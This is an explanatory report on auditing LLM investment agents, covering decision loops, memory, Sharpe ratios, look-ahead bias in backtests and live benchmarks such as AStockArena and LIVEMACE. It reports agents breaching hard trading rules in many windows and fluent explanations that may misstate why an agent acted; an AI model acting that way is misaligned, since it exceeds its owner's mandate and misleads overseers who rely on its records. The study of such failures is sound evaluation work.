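# Reliability and Auditability of LLM Agents That Make Repeated Investment Decisions

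## What an LLM investment agent does and what an audit must establish

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of existing text. An LLM investment agent is such a model connected to data sources, a memory and an order system so that it can choose and place trades, whereas a chatbot that gives investment advice leaves the trading to its user. The agent also differs from the trading algorithms that banks and funds have run for decades, because no programmer wrote the rule it uses to pick trades. It processes prices, headlines and company filings, much as a human analyst would, and generates written reasoning about what to buy or sell.

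Early research systems of this kind date from 2023. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that some agents now trade with real money, and private users can connect open-source ones to their own brokerage accounts. Anyone who gives an agent access to an account has to judge whether to rely on it, and an auditor may later have to work out what it did, so both need to know what happens when the agent runs.

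### One decision window

A decision window is one complete run of the agent, from reading its inputs to trading or holding. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 246 such windows each between March and June 2026. Each model had a simulated account of 1 million yuan and could trade ten stocks on Shanghai's STAR Market. The windows were at 10:30, 11:30 and 14:00 each trading day. A window in a system like this goes roughly as follows.

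1. The agent retrieves market data and text. In AStockArena it could ask for prices, technical indicators, company announcements and up to 20 news items per stock from the previous 30 days. The researchers froze this material when the window opened, so that every model saw the same information.
2. It reads its account: cash, shares held, shares it may sell today. An agent with a memory also fetches notes from earlier windows.
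3. It reasons. The model alternates between written reasoning and further requests for data, a pattern that researchers call ReAct. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 30 of these steps.
4. It submits an order or decides to hold. Ordinary software then checks the order. AStockArena rejected any order that exceeded the available cash, sold shares the account did not own, or put more than half the account into one stock.
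5. It receives the fill, meaning the number of shares that actually changed hands and the price. The simulator filled every valid order at once and in full, which a real market often does not.
6. An agent with a memory writes to it: what it did, why, and what it expects next.

An agent also makes a decision when it holds. Only about a third of the 3,198 windows contained trades that the researchers reviewed, and one model, GPT-5.1, never traded.

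Other systems add more steps between the model's reasoning and the order. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a loop with a risk review before execution and a reflection step before the memory update. In *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026), the model can only propose an order. A separate gate checks the proposal against the user's mandate, which has an expiry date and limits instruments, order size, total exposure, borrowing and daily activity. The system then distinguishes between accepted, rejected and unresolved orders. If the broker's reply never arrives, the order counts as unresolved, because the broker may have accepted it. An agent that treated the missing reply as a failure and resubmitted the order could buy twice.

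### What carries over to the next window

An agent's state is the positions, cash, stored notes and beliefs that carry over from one decision window to the next. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran five models every four hours for about 30 days on live prices with simulated money, and never reset the accounts. Shares bought in one window leave less cash for the next and expose the account to every price move in between. The agent's trajectory is the sequence of its decisions and account states. A mistake early in a trajectory can therefore affect later decisions that look reasonable when a reviewer checks them one at a time.

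Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trade in NVIDIA shares. On Day 1 an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", enters the agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3. On Day 5 it orders 1,000 more, but the broker fills only 800. The agent's book now shows 3,000 shares, but the broker's shows 2,800. A loss on Day 9 starts a review.

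The two faults in this account need different checks. Reconciliation, which means comparing the agent's view of its positions and cash with the broker's records, would expose the missing 200 shares the same day. It would not expose the false belief, because the broker doesn't record what the agent believes. Examining the news that the agent retrieved on Day 5 would not help much either, because the false headline may by then survive only in a note that the agent wrote four days earlier.

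Agents with the same design also store different amounts depending on the model. In the memory version of Zhao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times and kept one note, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accumulated 93 notes. An auditor cannot tell from a system diagram how much the past influences a particular agent's orders.

### The main designs

One of the early systems was FinMem, a single agent with a memory, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FinMem*, tested on individual American stocks. Once a day it chose to buy, sell or hold. Its memory had three layers: daily news went into the shallow one, quarterly reports into the middle one and annual reports into the deep one. For each item FinMem computed a recency score,

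recency = e^(−age in days / Q),

with Q set to 14, 90 and 365 for the three layers. A two-week-old headline thus keeps a score of about 0.37, and an annual report of the same age about 0.96. FinMem added scores for relevance and importance, and put the highest-ranking items from each layer in front of the model.

FinMem raised the importance of items it identified as pivotal to a successful investment, and could promote them to a deeper layer, where they lasted longer. This matters when auditing systems derived from FinMem, because a false item that happened to precede a gain could be reinforced in the same way as a true one.

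*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system modelled on a trading firm, with an LLM in every role. Four kinds of analyst cover company accounts, public sentiment, news and price patterns. A bullish and a bearish researcher argue over the analysts' reports, a trader makes a decision, a risk team debates it from three attitudes to risk, and a fund manager gives final approval. Xiao and colleagues tested the system on three months of early 2024 and argued that traders could understand and debug its decisions because the agents explained them in plain language. Ren and colleagues treat such explanations as claims to test. An auditor also has more outputs to check when agents work as a team, since an analyst's error may first become visible in the trader's order.

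Designs also differ in who controls the order of the steps. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei et al., 2025) calls an agent adaptive if the model chooses its tools as it goes, and procedural if it follows fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. Either type can be a single agent or a team. If a procedural agent skips its risk check, it has malfunctioned, and a log of completed stages will show the omission. An adaptive agent can buy shares without ever opening the company's accounts and still be working as designed, so the reviewer needs to know which tools it called and which it did not.

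### Return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown

Studies of these agents usually report three measures of performance. Take an account that starts with $100,000 and trades for four days.

| Day | Return on the day | Account at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | $102,000 |
| 2 | −1% | $100,980 |
| 3 | +3% | $104,009 |
| 4 | −2% | $101,929 |

The return over the whole period is the change in the account's value divided by its starting value, here 1.93%. Drawdown is the percentage fall from an earlier peak. The account ends 2% below its Day 3 peak. This is its maximum drawdown, because it never fell further than that.

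The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (the return on safe government debt) divided by the standard deviation of returns. The average daily return is 0.5% and the standard deviation is 2.38%, so with the risk-free rate set to zero, the daily ratio is 0.21. Analysts annualize the ratio by multiplying it by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year, which gives 3.3. Liu and colleagues calculate it this way.

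Xiao and colleagues call a Sharpe ratio above 3 excellent, so this four-day result would qualify. If the account had lost 4% on the last day instead of 2%, its average return and Sharpe ratio would both have been zero. Their own system, TradingAgents, reached a Sharpe ratio of 8.21 on Apple shares. They said this was above the range they expected and attributed it to a period with few pullbacks.

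Definitions of return also vary. Yu and colleagues added up logarithmic daily returns, which gives 69% for an account that doubles, while the table's method gives 100%. The gap is tiny for small gains, but readers comparing two published returns should check that both were calculated the same way.

### Four questions that people confuse

Four questions about an investment agent need separate answers: did it make money, did it act correctly, would it act the same way again, and can anyone else establish what happened? A good answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to the others.

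Suppose a company forecasts a profit of 500 million yuan. One agent buys 100,000 yuan of its shares after writing that the company has already earned the 500 million. Liu and colleagues found this kind of error, a forecast reported as realized earnings, in AStockArena. Another agent buys the same amount but reads the figure as a forecast, weighs it against the company's debts and stays within its mandate. If the share price then moves by 5%, both positions gain or lose the same 5,000 yuan.

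| | Price rises 5% | Price falls 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent mistakes the forecast for earned profit | Gains 5,000 yuan on a false figure | Loses 5,000 yuan on a false figure |
| Agent reads the forecast correctly | Gains 5,000 yuan on a sound decision | Loses 5,000 yuan on a sound decision |

The account balance shows whether a decision made or lost money, but not whether it was sound. A profitable mistake is probably the most dangerous of the table's four outcomes, because few people investigate a gain. A sound decision that loses money is also risky, because the owner may try to fix an agent that had nothing wrong with it.

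Returns can also be a poor guide to an agent's conduct over whole trajectories. Zhao and colleagues gave models a large set of tools and scored how well they found and used them. Grok-4.20 earned the highest return in that group but had the lowest tool score. In AStockArena, even the most profitable agent often traded for poorly supported reasons. Returns over one or four months are a noisy measure of good conduct, so these results don't show that it is worthless.

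An agent may act differently when given identical inputs again, because an LLM usually chooses its words partly at random. The agent that read the forecast correctly this morning might misread it on a second run. Another agent might be consistent but wrong, misreading the forecast every time. An auditor can distinguish these cases only by running each agent repeatedly on the same inputs.

The remaining question is whether the agent leaves enough evidence for someone to review its decisions. GLM 4.7, one of the models in AStockArena, left no valid report of its decision at 4 of the 30 points where reviewers examined its trades. Those trades may have been sensible, but the model gave no reasons that a reviewer could check. Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can use the records alone to reconstruct a single decision, including its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its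 tool calls, its output and any human intervention.

Reliability is the degree to which an agent acts consistently, on correct data and within its mandate, regardless of its returns. An agent is auditable if someone else can establish from records what it did, on what basis and with whose permission. If an auditable agent is unreliable, people can discover this from its records. A reliable agent that can't be audited is harder to accept, because nobody outside could confirm that it is reliable.

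### Why older oversight fits badly

Financial firms already supervise trading algorithms and statistical models. Ren and colleagues argue that this supervision relies on three assumptions, none of which holds for LLM agents.

Supervisors could once assume that someone had written down the logic of a decision, so that an examiner could inspect it. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. An examiner can read such a method and test its parts. US agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Yu and colleagues promoted FinMem partly because earlier trading systems built on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, were already "black boxes". LLM agents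 add a fluent explanation of the decision, which may misstate why the agent acted and which a reader can easily mistake for the logic itself.

The next assumption is that the system's state is the firm's book, which staff reconcile with outside records. In the British counterpart to RTS 6, the European Union's technical standard for algorithmic trading, *Article 17 Post-trade controls* requires a firm to keep complete, accurate and consistent records of trades and accounts. The firm must also reconcile its own trading logs with information from trading venues, brokers, clearing members and other business partners. *Algorithmic trading* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, ties this duty to the management of market and credit risk. Reconciliation still works for an agent's shares and cash. But part of an LLM agent's state is in its notes, and no broker or exchange has a copy of a note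 such as "NVDA outlook positive" for the firm to check against.

Oversight also assumes that a validated system will produce the same action from the same inputs until the firm makes a controlled change. Article 5 of RTS 6, in the handbook of the FCA, the British financial regulator (*Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, 2017), requires clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before a firm deploys or substantially updates it. To apply those methods to an update, the firm must know when it happens. But many agents run on models hosted by an outside vendor, who can change the model while the firm's own code stays the same. Even if the model doesn't change, two runs on identical inputs may produce different trade orders.

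Many of the older controls and records are still useful. Limits on order size still bind whatever the model writes, and the order trail still shows what the agent bought, when and for which account. According to Ren and colleagues, the trail no longer shows why the agent made a trade, so an auditor has to look for the reason in records of the agent's inputs, state, configuration and authorization.

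## Checking whether the track record shows skill

People usually offer an agent's track record as the first evidence of its skill. Most records come from a backtest, in which researchers run the agent over past prices and news as if each day were the present. A good result may reflect skill, but it may also come from a model that learned the outcome in training, a lucky choice of stocks or months, or simulated trades that cost less than real ones. It makes sense to check for leakage from training first, because no statistical test can make a backtest valid if the model had already learned the outcomes.

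Few published tests pass all of these checks. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on LLM trading. Of the 75 that contained a trading test, only five included trading costs, controlled for leakage and gave a count of the trials behind the result. This share is approximate because Zhang drew the papers from one curated collection, used language models to code them and sells research tools in this area. But a script checked a quotation behind every code, and a second coder who reviewed 18 of the papers agreed on 89% to 100% of them, depending on the item coded.

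### Did the model already know the outcome?

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Suppose researchers test a model with a cutoff of October 2023 on the stock market of 2021. Even if they restrict it to point-in-time data, meaning data exactly as it stood on each simulated day, the results may still be too good, because its training data includes two years of later articles about which shares rose and why. Training stores some of this information in the model's parameters, so filtering the data feed cannot remove it. Test results have look-ahead bias when they benefit from information nobody had at the simulated date.

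Models have memorized a good deal of market history. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three models 2,000 questions about the period from January 2022 to June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a particular day. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of major events.

They also tested five trading agents, including FinMem and TradingAgents, all running on GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 shares in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount both times, 13.8% and 13.4%. After the cutoff, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

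The drop alone is limited evidence of recall, because half a year is a short time for measuring a Sharpe ratio, all five agents faced the same two markets, and periods with equal returns can differ in many other ways. Li, Zeng and colleagues therefore also altered the agents' inputs, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with a random series. After these changes, 82% of FinMem's predictions and 69% of TradingAgents' stayed the same. This is consistent with recall, but an agent that made little use of its inputs for another reason would behave the same way. The test also included no dates after the cutoff for comparison.

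In a more direct experiment, they trained two small models on market data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022. One model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72%, while its accuracy on data it had not seen fell by about a fifth.

Telling a model to ignore everything after the simulated date fails because the instruction only adds text to the prompt and does not change the model's parameters. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which a model listed COVID-19 as a risk when reading earnings calls from 2019, and telling it to ignore later knowledge did not help. The instruction also works only if a model can tell which facts it has learned, which is doubtful. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests this by comparing models' claims to know dated financial facts with their actual answers.

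A date in the prompt can be enough to trigger the memory. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data, as first published, and asked for bullish or bearish market hypotheses. Some prompts included the true date, some hid it, and some gave a false one. If a model becomes more bearish about the same figures when the prompt dates them to October 2008, it is using information about the crisis from its training data. All six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025 reacted to dates in this way. None of the three 2024 models in which Jia could measure the effect did, so the problem has probably grown with newer models.

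**Effective knowledge cutoffs.** Jia also asked the models for the market outcome of each month, giving only the date and repeating the question up to 20 times. A model's effective cutoff was the last month whose outcome it recalled in more than a tenth of its attempts. Seven models had both a measurable effective cutoff and an official cutoff. The effective cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five of them, the same for one, and a month later for one. For GPT-5.5, the effective cutoff was June 2025 and the official one was December 2025.

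A test that starts after the official date still usually has a margin of safety. Comparing models over one shared period is a problem because the measured cutoffs spanned 22 months, so the period may lie inside one model's memory and outside another's. Memory also tends to fade gradually, so *FinCutBench* (2026) estimates both when a model's financial knowledge starts to decline and when it ends. The cautious choice is to start the test after the later of the official and measured dates. In 29 of the 75 papers with a trading test, Zhang could not determine whether the test came after the model's cutoff.

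A cleaner remedy for look-ahead bias is to train models only on text published before the simulated date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a separate version of their model, ChronoBERT, for each year from 1999 to 2024. They used it to predict next-day returns from company news between 2008 and mid-2023. Each day, a simulated portfolio bought the tenth of shares with the best forecasts and sold short the tenth with the worst. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 4.80. With Llama 3.1, which is more than 50 times larger and has a training cutoff of December 2023, after the test period ended, the same method reached 4.90. The difference was not statistically significant, and He, Lv and colleagues concluded that look-ahead bias is modest in this task.

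That is compatible with the results in *Profit Mirage*, because the two studies used models differently. ChronoBERT only turns news into numbers, and a separate statistical model fitted to earlier returns makes the forecast. Training data also probably contains little about how a minor company's shares moved on the day after a routine announcement, whereas many articles describe Nvidia's rise in 2023, so an agent that reasons in words about famous companies has more memorized information to draw on.

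The gap does widen when the language model makes the prediction itself. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced date-limited models that can follow instructions. Ren and colleagues report that these models reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models, so at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. The rest reflects both leakage and the date-limited models' training on less text. *DatedGPT* (2026) also found that models without look-ahead bias could predict next-day returns from headlines.

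Such models are small, however, and nobody can use them to test an agent that will run on a leading commercial model. Two other remedies work with any model whose operator gives enough access. The first, described in *Agentic Trading* (2026), withholds asset names and dates during tests. The model still has the knowledge, though, and according to Ren and colleagues, models can reconstruct hidden company names from small clues. The second, FinCAD, estimates what a prompt makes the model recall and subtracts it from the output. It cut inflated returns by up to 67%. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), which introduced FinCAD, also checks whether the correction brings the models' ranking on old data closer to their ranking on data from after the cutoff. This check is sensible because a correction could lower returns without removing any leakage.

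### Is the test long and wide enough?

FinMem's original evaluation covered five stocks over six months, and the test of TradingAgents covered three stocks over three months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least three years of testing for a strategy that trades daily. The median test in Zhang's audit lasted 12 months, and of the 54 papers that reported how many assets they tested, 20 tested ten or fewer.

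Small tests often use famous winners such as Tesla and Amazon, so the choice of stocks already reflects knowledge of the future. Leaving out companies that later failed has a similar effect, known as survivorship bias. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) reports a surprisingly large bias from the less obvious mistake of testing on the companies in an index at the end of the period. Some of those companies are in the index because their shares did well.

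Li, Kim and colleagues built FINSABER, a backtesting framework with data from 2000 to 2024 that includes delisted companies. They first repeated FinMem's original evaluation, in which its developers had reported a 62% return on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023. The rerun returned 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both results still beat holding Tesla shares, which lost 20%, but on Microsoft both versions did worse than holding the shares.

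They then extended the test to cover two decades and shares chosen by fixed rules. The table gives Sharpe ratios for FinMem and the other LLM system in the comparison, FinAgent.

| Shares tested | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Netflix | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.51 |
| Random selections (91 shares) | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Shares with strong past returns (84 shares) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

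Most of the advantage disappears. FinAgent earned a higher average return than buy and hold on the shares in the last row, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but with a lower Sharpe ratio. Most of the 20 years came before the models' cutoffs, so any leakage should have helped the agents, yet they still did worse than buy and hold. The result is strong evidence against the early claims, but weaker evidence about agents built today because it covers only two systems running on models that are now old.

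Breadth can also mean more kinds of asset. PortBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests portfolios across several asset classes and scores each stage of the decision, according to the comparison in *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026). It is a backtest without trading costs, so a good score doesn't show whether an agent would pass the later checks.

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 20 large American stocks for 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. The researchers write in the abstract of the March 2026 revision that most models struggle to beat buy and hold, but in the results section they write that most models beat it.

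The reported figures support the results section for that period. A buy-and-hold portfolio with equal amounts of all 20 stocks returned 0.4%, and eight of the 13 models earned more. Eleven models ranked above the portfolio on a score that combined return, drawdown, and return relative to downside risk. Three of those 11, including GPT-5, did worse than the portfolio on both return measures and ranked above it because their drawdowns were smaller.

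The abstract's conclusion fits a different period, January to April 2025, when the market fell. Chen and colleagues reran the models on those months, and every one did worse than buy and hold. When the market rose from May to August, they all beat buy and hold, and GPT-OSS-120B moved from last place to first. Returns also varied with the number of stocks. Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% with five stocks, gained 3.2% with ten and 1.9% with 20, and lost 0.5% with 30. Because the results depend on the period and the stocks included, they do not yet show whether the models have skill.

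### Could it be luck?

The usual way to separate an average return from noise is the t-statistic, which divides the average by its standard error. An agent with no skill gets a t of 2 or more about once in 40 tests. If m is the average daily return above the risk-free rate, s the standard deviation and n the number of trading days, then

t = m / (s / √n) = (m / s) × √n.

The annual Sharpe ratio is (m / s) × √252, which gives a convenient rule:

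t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years.

StockBench's test lasts 82 days, or 0.33 of a trading year. The expected t-statistic is the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would finish the test with an expected t-statistic of about 0.57.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Expected t after 82 days | Expected t after one year | Time until expected t is 2 |
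|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.14 | 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 1.71 | 3 | about 5 months |

Even after four years, the agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has a 50% chance of a t-statistic above 2. The four-day account in the earlier example has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 3.3 but a t-statistic of just 0.42. The rule assumes that daily returns are independent and roughly normally distributed. Real returns have more extreme days, so the actual uncertainty is often larger.

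A high t-statistic against zero may also show only that the market rose. To test for skill, an auditor should subtract the return of an index, or of a passive portfolio with similar risk, before calculating t. Qu and Chen cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which passive exposure explained much of the return that remained after leakage controls, and stock selection explained less.

**Allowing for every strategy tried** The calculation above assumes that researchers chose one agent in advance. Developers usually try many prompts, models and settings and publish the best result. The more versions they try, the better the best one looks, even if none has any skill. The next table shows the highest annual Sharpe ratio to expect among several unrelated strategies with no skill.

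| Strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, one-year test | Best Sharpe ratio, 82-day test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

StockBench tested 13 models. They all traded the same stocks, so their results were far from independent, and the best result to expect from luck alone is lower than the table shows. In Zhang's audit, only 13 papers stated a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. A developer could expect to reach that ratio in a one-year test by picking the best of about 25 useless strategies.

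David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for this. Despite its name it is a probability. In simplified form,

deflated Sharpe ratio ≈ Φ[(observed Sharpe ratio − best expected from luck) × √years],

where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability under the normal distribution. Suppose an agent shows a Sharpe ratio of 3 over one year. Had it been the only one tried, its t would be 3 and luck an unlikely explanation. If it was the best of 100, the calculation is Φ(3 − 2.5), or about 69%, well short of the 95% that researchers commonly ask for. The full formula also takes account of lopsided returns and extreme days, and estimates the spread of results from the trials themselves.

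An auditor can calculate the deflated ratio only with a record of every version the developers tried, including those they abandoned. Such records are rare. Zhang found 23 papers that reported a number of trials, but in 13 of them the number referred to repeated runs of one configuration, which show how much a single agent varies rather than how many versions were tried. Seven more papers reported a result already adjusted for multiple trials.

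An agent with a low t-statistic may still have skill. A high t-statistic does not rule out the other faults, because if the model memorized the test period, both its t-statistic and its deflated Sharpe ratio will be high.

### Would real trades have earned the same?

A backtest has to assume when each order fills, at what price and at what cost. The costs include commissions, the spread between buying and selling prices, and slippage, which is the difference between the price the agent expected and the one it got. Slippage grows when a large order moves the market.

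If an agent sells a fifth of its account every day and buys something else with the money, it trades 40% of the account's value a day, or about 100 times the account's value in a year. At a cost of 0.1% of the value traded, it pays about 10% of the account annually. If it beat the index by 6 percentage points before costs, a cost of 0.06% would erase that lead. Zhang recommends that every study publish this break-even cost, which lets readers compare it with whatever cost they think realistic.

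Timing can matter as much. An agent that uses the closing price to decide normally cannot trade at that price, because the market has closed by the time it knows the price. In *Beyond Agent Architecture*, Yao and Zheng (2026) call for studies to state whether an agent that forms a signal at the close trades at that close, the next open or the next close. They checked whether a reader could reconstruct such assumptions fully, partly or not at all from each of 30 trading studies, and found that the studies generally described their agents more clearly than their test conditions. In a worked example with ten American stocks, they also found that including explicit costs and timing could considerably reduce the results, though they offer the example only as an illustration.

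Of the 75 trading tests in Zhang's audit, 38 deducted no trading costs. Another 30 applied a flat rate, typically 0.05% to 0.2% per trade or a fixed commission, and seven estimated costs from market data. StockBench's developers acknowledge that it leaves costs out.

Simulated returns can depend heavily on assumptions about how orders are executed. In the simulations in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, the average return was 48.6% with ideal execution, 42.3% with realistic execution, and 33.0% when orders also arrived late. In the last case, only 72% of the requested volume was filled.

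Trading costs can change how agents rank because agents trade at different rates. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) isolates this effect by having 12 strategies trade identical price paths under six execution settings. An auditor can similarly replay one agent's orders under several cost assumptions.

Cost estimates can also be too high. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites research on $1.7 trillion of institutional trades in which actual costs were about a tenth of common academic estimates. A private user with a retail broker is unlikely to get costs as low as those institutions did. The safest estimates come from the fills of the account the agent will use.

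### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, the agent trades on prices that nobody knows yet, which eliminates leakage from training. A live test also prevents researchers from choosing a favourable period afterwards, if they fix the agent and the end date in advance and report every agent they entered. Only six of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit used a live test. DeepFund, a live benchmark from 2025, was an early example, though Qu and Chen note that it did not model trading costs.

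The weakness of live tests is that they are short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents for 50 days on stocks and prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events, and found that success in one market did not carry over to the other. If all 50 were trading days, an agent would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.5 to reach a t-statistic of 2. LIVEMACE and Alpha Arena, a public contest with real money, were also short. Models released in autumn 2026 have had at most a few months to build a record, so there is even less live evidence about them.

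Many live tests use simulated orders rather than real money, so the agent's trades cannot move the market. Researchers also cannot rerun the same live month to see whether the agent would succeed again. They can run several copies of the agent at the same time, which is worth doing because identical agents may trade differently, but all the copies face the same market.

Qu and Chen used both kinds of test. They ran five models through a year-long backtest with leakage controls, repeating the reliable configurations five times. They then ran the models through four weeks of live paper trading with a broker. After realistic costs, the agents beat defensive portfolios but did not clearly beat the index. This is one of the more careful results available, but a year is still a short record by the arithmetic above.

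A backtest on data from after the model's cutoff is a reasonable compromise because researchers can repeat it, vary the costs and include many stocks. But the model's age limits the length of the test. GPT-5.5 has an official cutoff of December 2025, so it had 11 clean months by the end of November 2026. Over that period, a true Sharpe ratio of 1 gives an expected t of 0.96. The count starts again when the operator switches to a newer model, and few agents are likely to keep one model for the four years that such a ratio requires. A track record can therefore reveal a bad agent or an implausible claim much sooner than it can confirm modest skill.

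## Observing how the agent behaves over a long run of decisions

A few months of returns are rarely enough to show whether an agent has skill. But the agent may make hundreds of decisions in that time, and a reviewer can compare each one with those before it. The full sequence shows whether the agent keeps to its limits, follows its own plans and changes its habits after a loss.

### How errors accumulate

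Take an agent that has a 1% chance in each decision window of storing a false belief, such as a misread earnings figure. The chance that it stores at least one in n windows is

1 − 0.99^n.

If an agent has an independent 1% chance of storing a false belief in each window, the chance that it has stored at least one reaches 50% after 69 windows and about 92% after 246, the number each model completed in AStockArena. To keep that chance at 5% over 246 windows, the agent could store a false belief in only about one window in 4,800.

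The 1% is an illustration, and the formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every window. Real errors probably cluster, because one misleading article can affect several windows in a row. For the same average error rate, clustering makes an error-free run more likely, but a run that does go wrong contains more errors.

How long a false belief lasts matters as much as how often one appears. An agent that drops each belief after five windows has a false one in memory during about 5% of its windows, compared with 39% if it keeps beliefs for 50 windows. The calculation is the same whether the false belief arose because the agent misread something or because someone corrupted its memory.

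Designers often set this lifetime in windows rather than days. In CLQT, the benchmark by Qu and Chen, a record of a single event loses 5% of its retrieval weight each window, so the weight halves after about 13.5 windows. That is about half a year in their backtest, which traded every two weeks, but less than a week for an agent with three windows a day.

An agent that is wrong about its account can do damage within minutes. In one run of LIVEMACE, the live test by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed a trade and then checked its positions. The trade did not appear because the platform's account data lagged. The model took this for a delay in execution and placed the same trade several more times. Zhao and colleagues discarded the run because their platform had caused the lag, which is fair when comparing models. An owner should still test how an agent handles such a lag, since a broker's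 data can lag too.

### Thirty days of live decisions

LIVEMACE ran from 13 April to 13 May 2026, with a decision every four hours, or about 180 per account. The five models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok-4.20, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. They traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 American stocks from simulated accounts of $10,000. Each model ran as a basic agent and in versions that added a large set of tools, a memory, written trading rules or a team of specialist agents.

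Zhao and colleagues ranked the models every day by return so far and, separately, by how well they used the added feature. They then counted how often two models swapped places from one day to the next.

| Version | Pairs compared | Swaps in return ranking | Swaps in capability ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 180 | 21 | 0 |
| Memory | 280 | 19 | 5 |
| Trading rules | 300 | 19 | 8 |
| Team | 180 | 29 | 2 |

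The capability rankings settled quickly, which is useful to a reviewer with only a month of records. Part of the contrast with cumulative returns arises because capability scores are averages, which steady as observations accumulate, whereas one large market move can reorder the returns on any day. A stable score can also be wrong. Language models judged much of the tool score and all of the memory score, and the judges of memory use included GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max, which therefore rated themselves as well as other models. When Zhao and colleagues changed the judge, the order of the models on tool use stayed the same, but the middle of the order on memory use changed.

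**Memory.** GPT-5.4 searched its memory often but kept only one note. It relied on a rule to avoid buying Bitcoin or Ether near a recent high when a momentum indicator was also high. The rule never went out of date because the "recent high" moves with the price. In 88% of the decisions the researchers analysed, the model concluded that it had nothing new to store.

| Model | Searches | Entries kept | Return without memory | Return with memory | Maximum drawdown without | Maximum drawdown with |
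|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 332 | 1 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 712 | 41 | −0.1% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 319 | 93 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 291 | 12 | −2.1% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 415 | 11 | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

Memory raised returns for two models and lowered them for three, but it reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of intervals for all five. The stored notes partly explain this, because they were mostly advice to be cautious. On 7 and 8 May, DeepSeek retrieved a note about waiting for trading volume to recover and left more than $9,000 of its roughly $10,000 in cash. Qwen stayed out of a rally in the cryptocurrency Solana because of its notes, while the version without memory bought into it.

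An account that holds more cash will usually have smaller losses, so the lower drawdowns do not show that memory improved the models' judgement. Each model also had only one account of each kind, and two identical agents can end a month with different returns. When Qu and Chen repeated their memory test, removing memory raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.52 on average, with individual runs between 0.24 and 0.72, while the ratio typically varied by 0.42 between runs of an unchanged agent. On present evidence, nobody can predict whether memory will help a given agent's returns.

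The version with written rules capped any one asset at 15% of the account and required at least 10% in cash, among other hard rules. Software checked each window afterwards and passed it only if it met every hard rule.

| Model | Return | Windows that met every hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.8% | 88% |
| Grok-4.20 | 3.1% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 68% |
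| Qwen3-Max | 4.4% | 61% |

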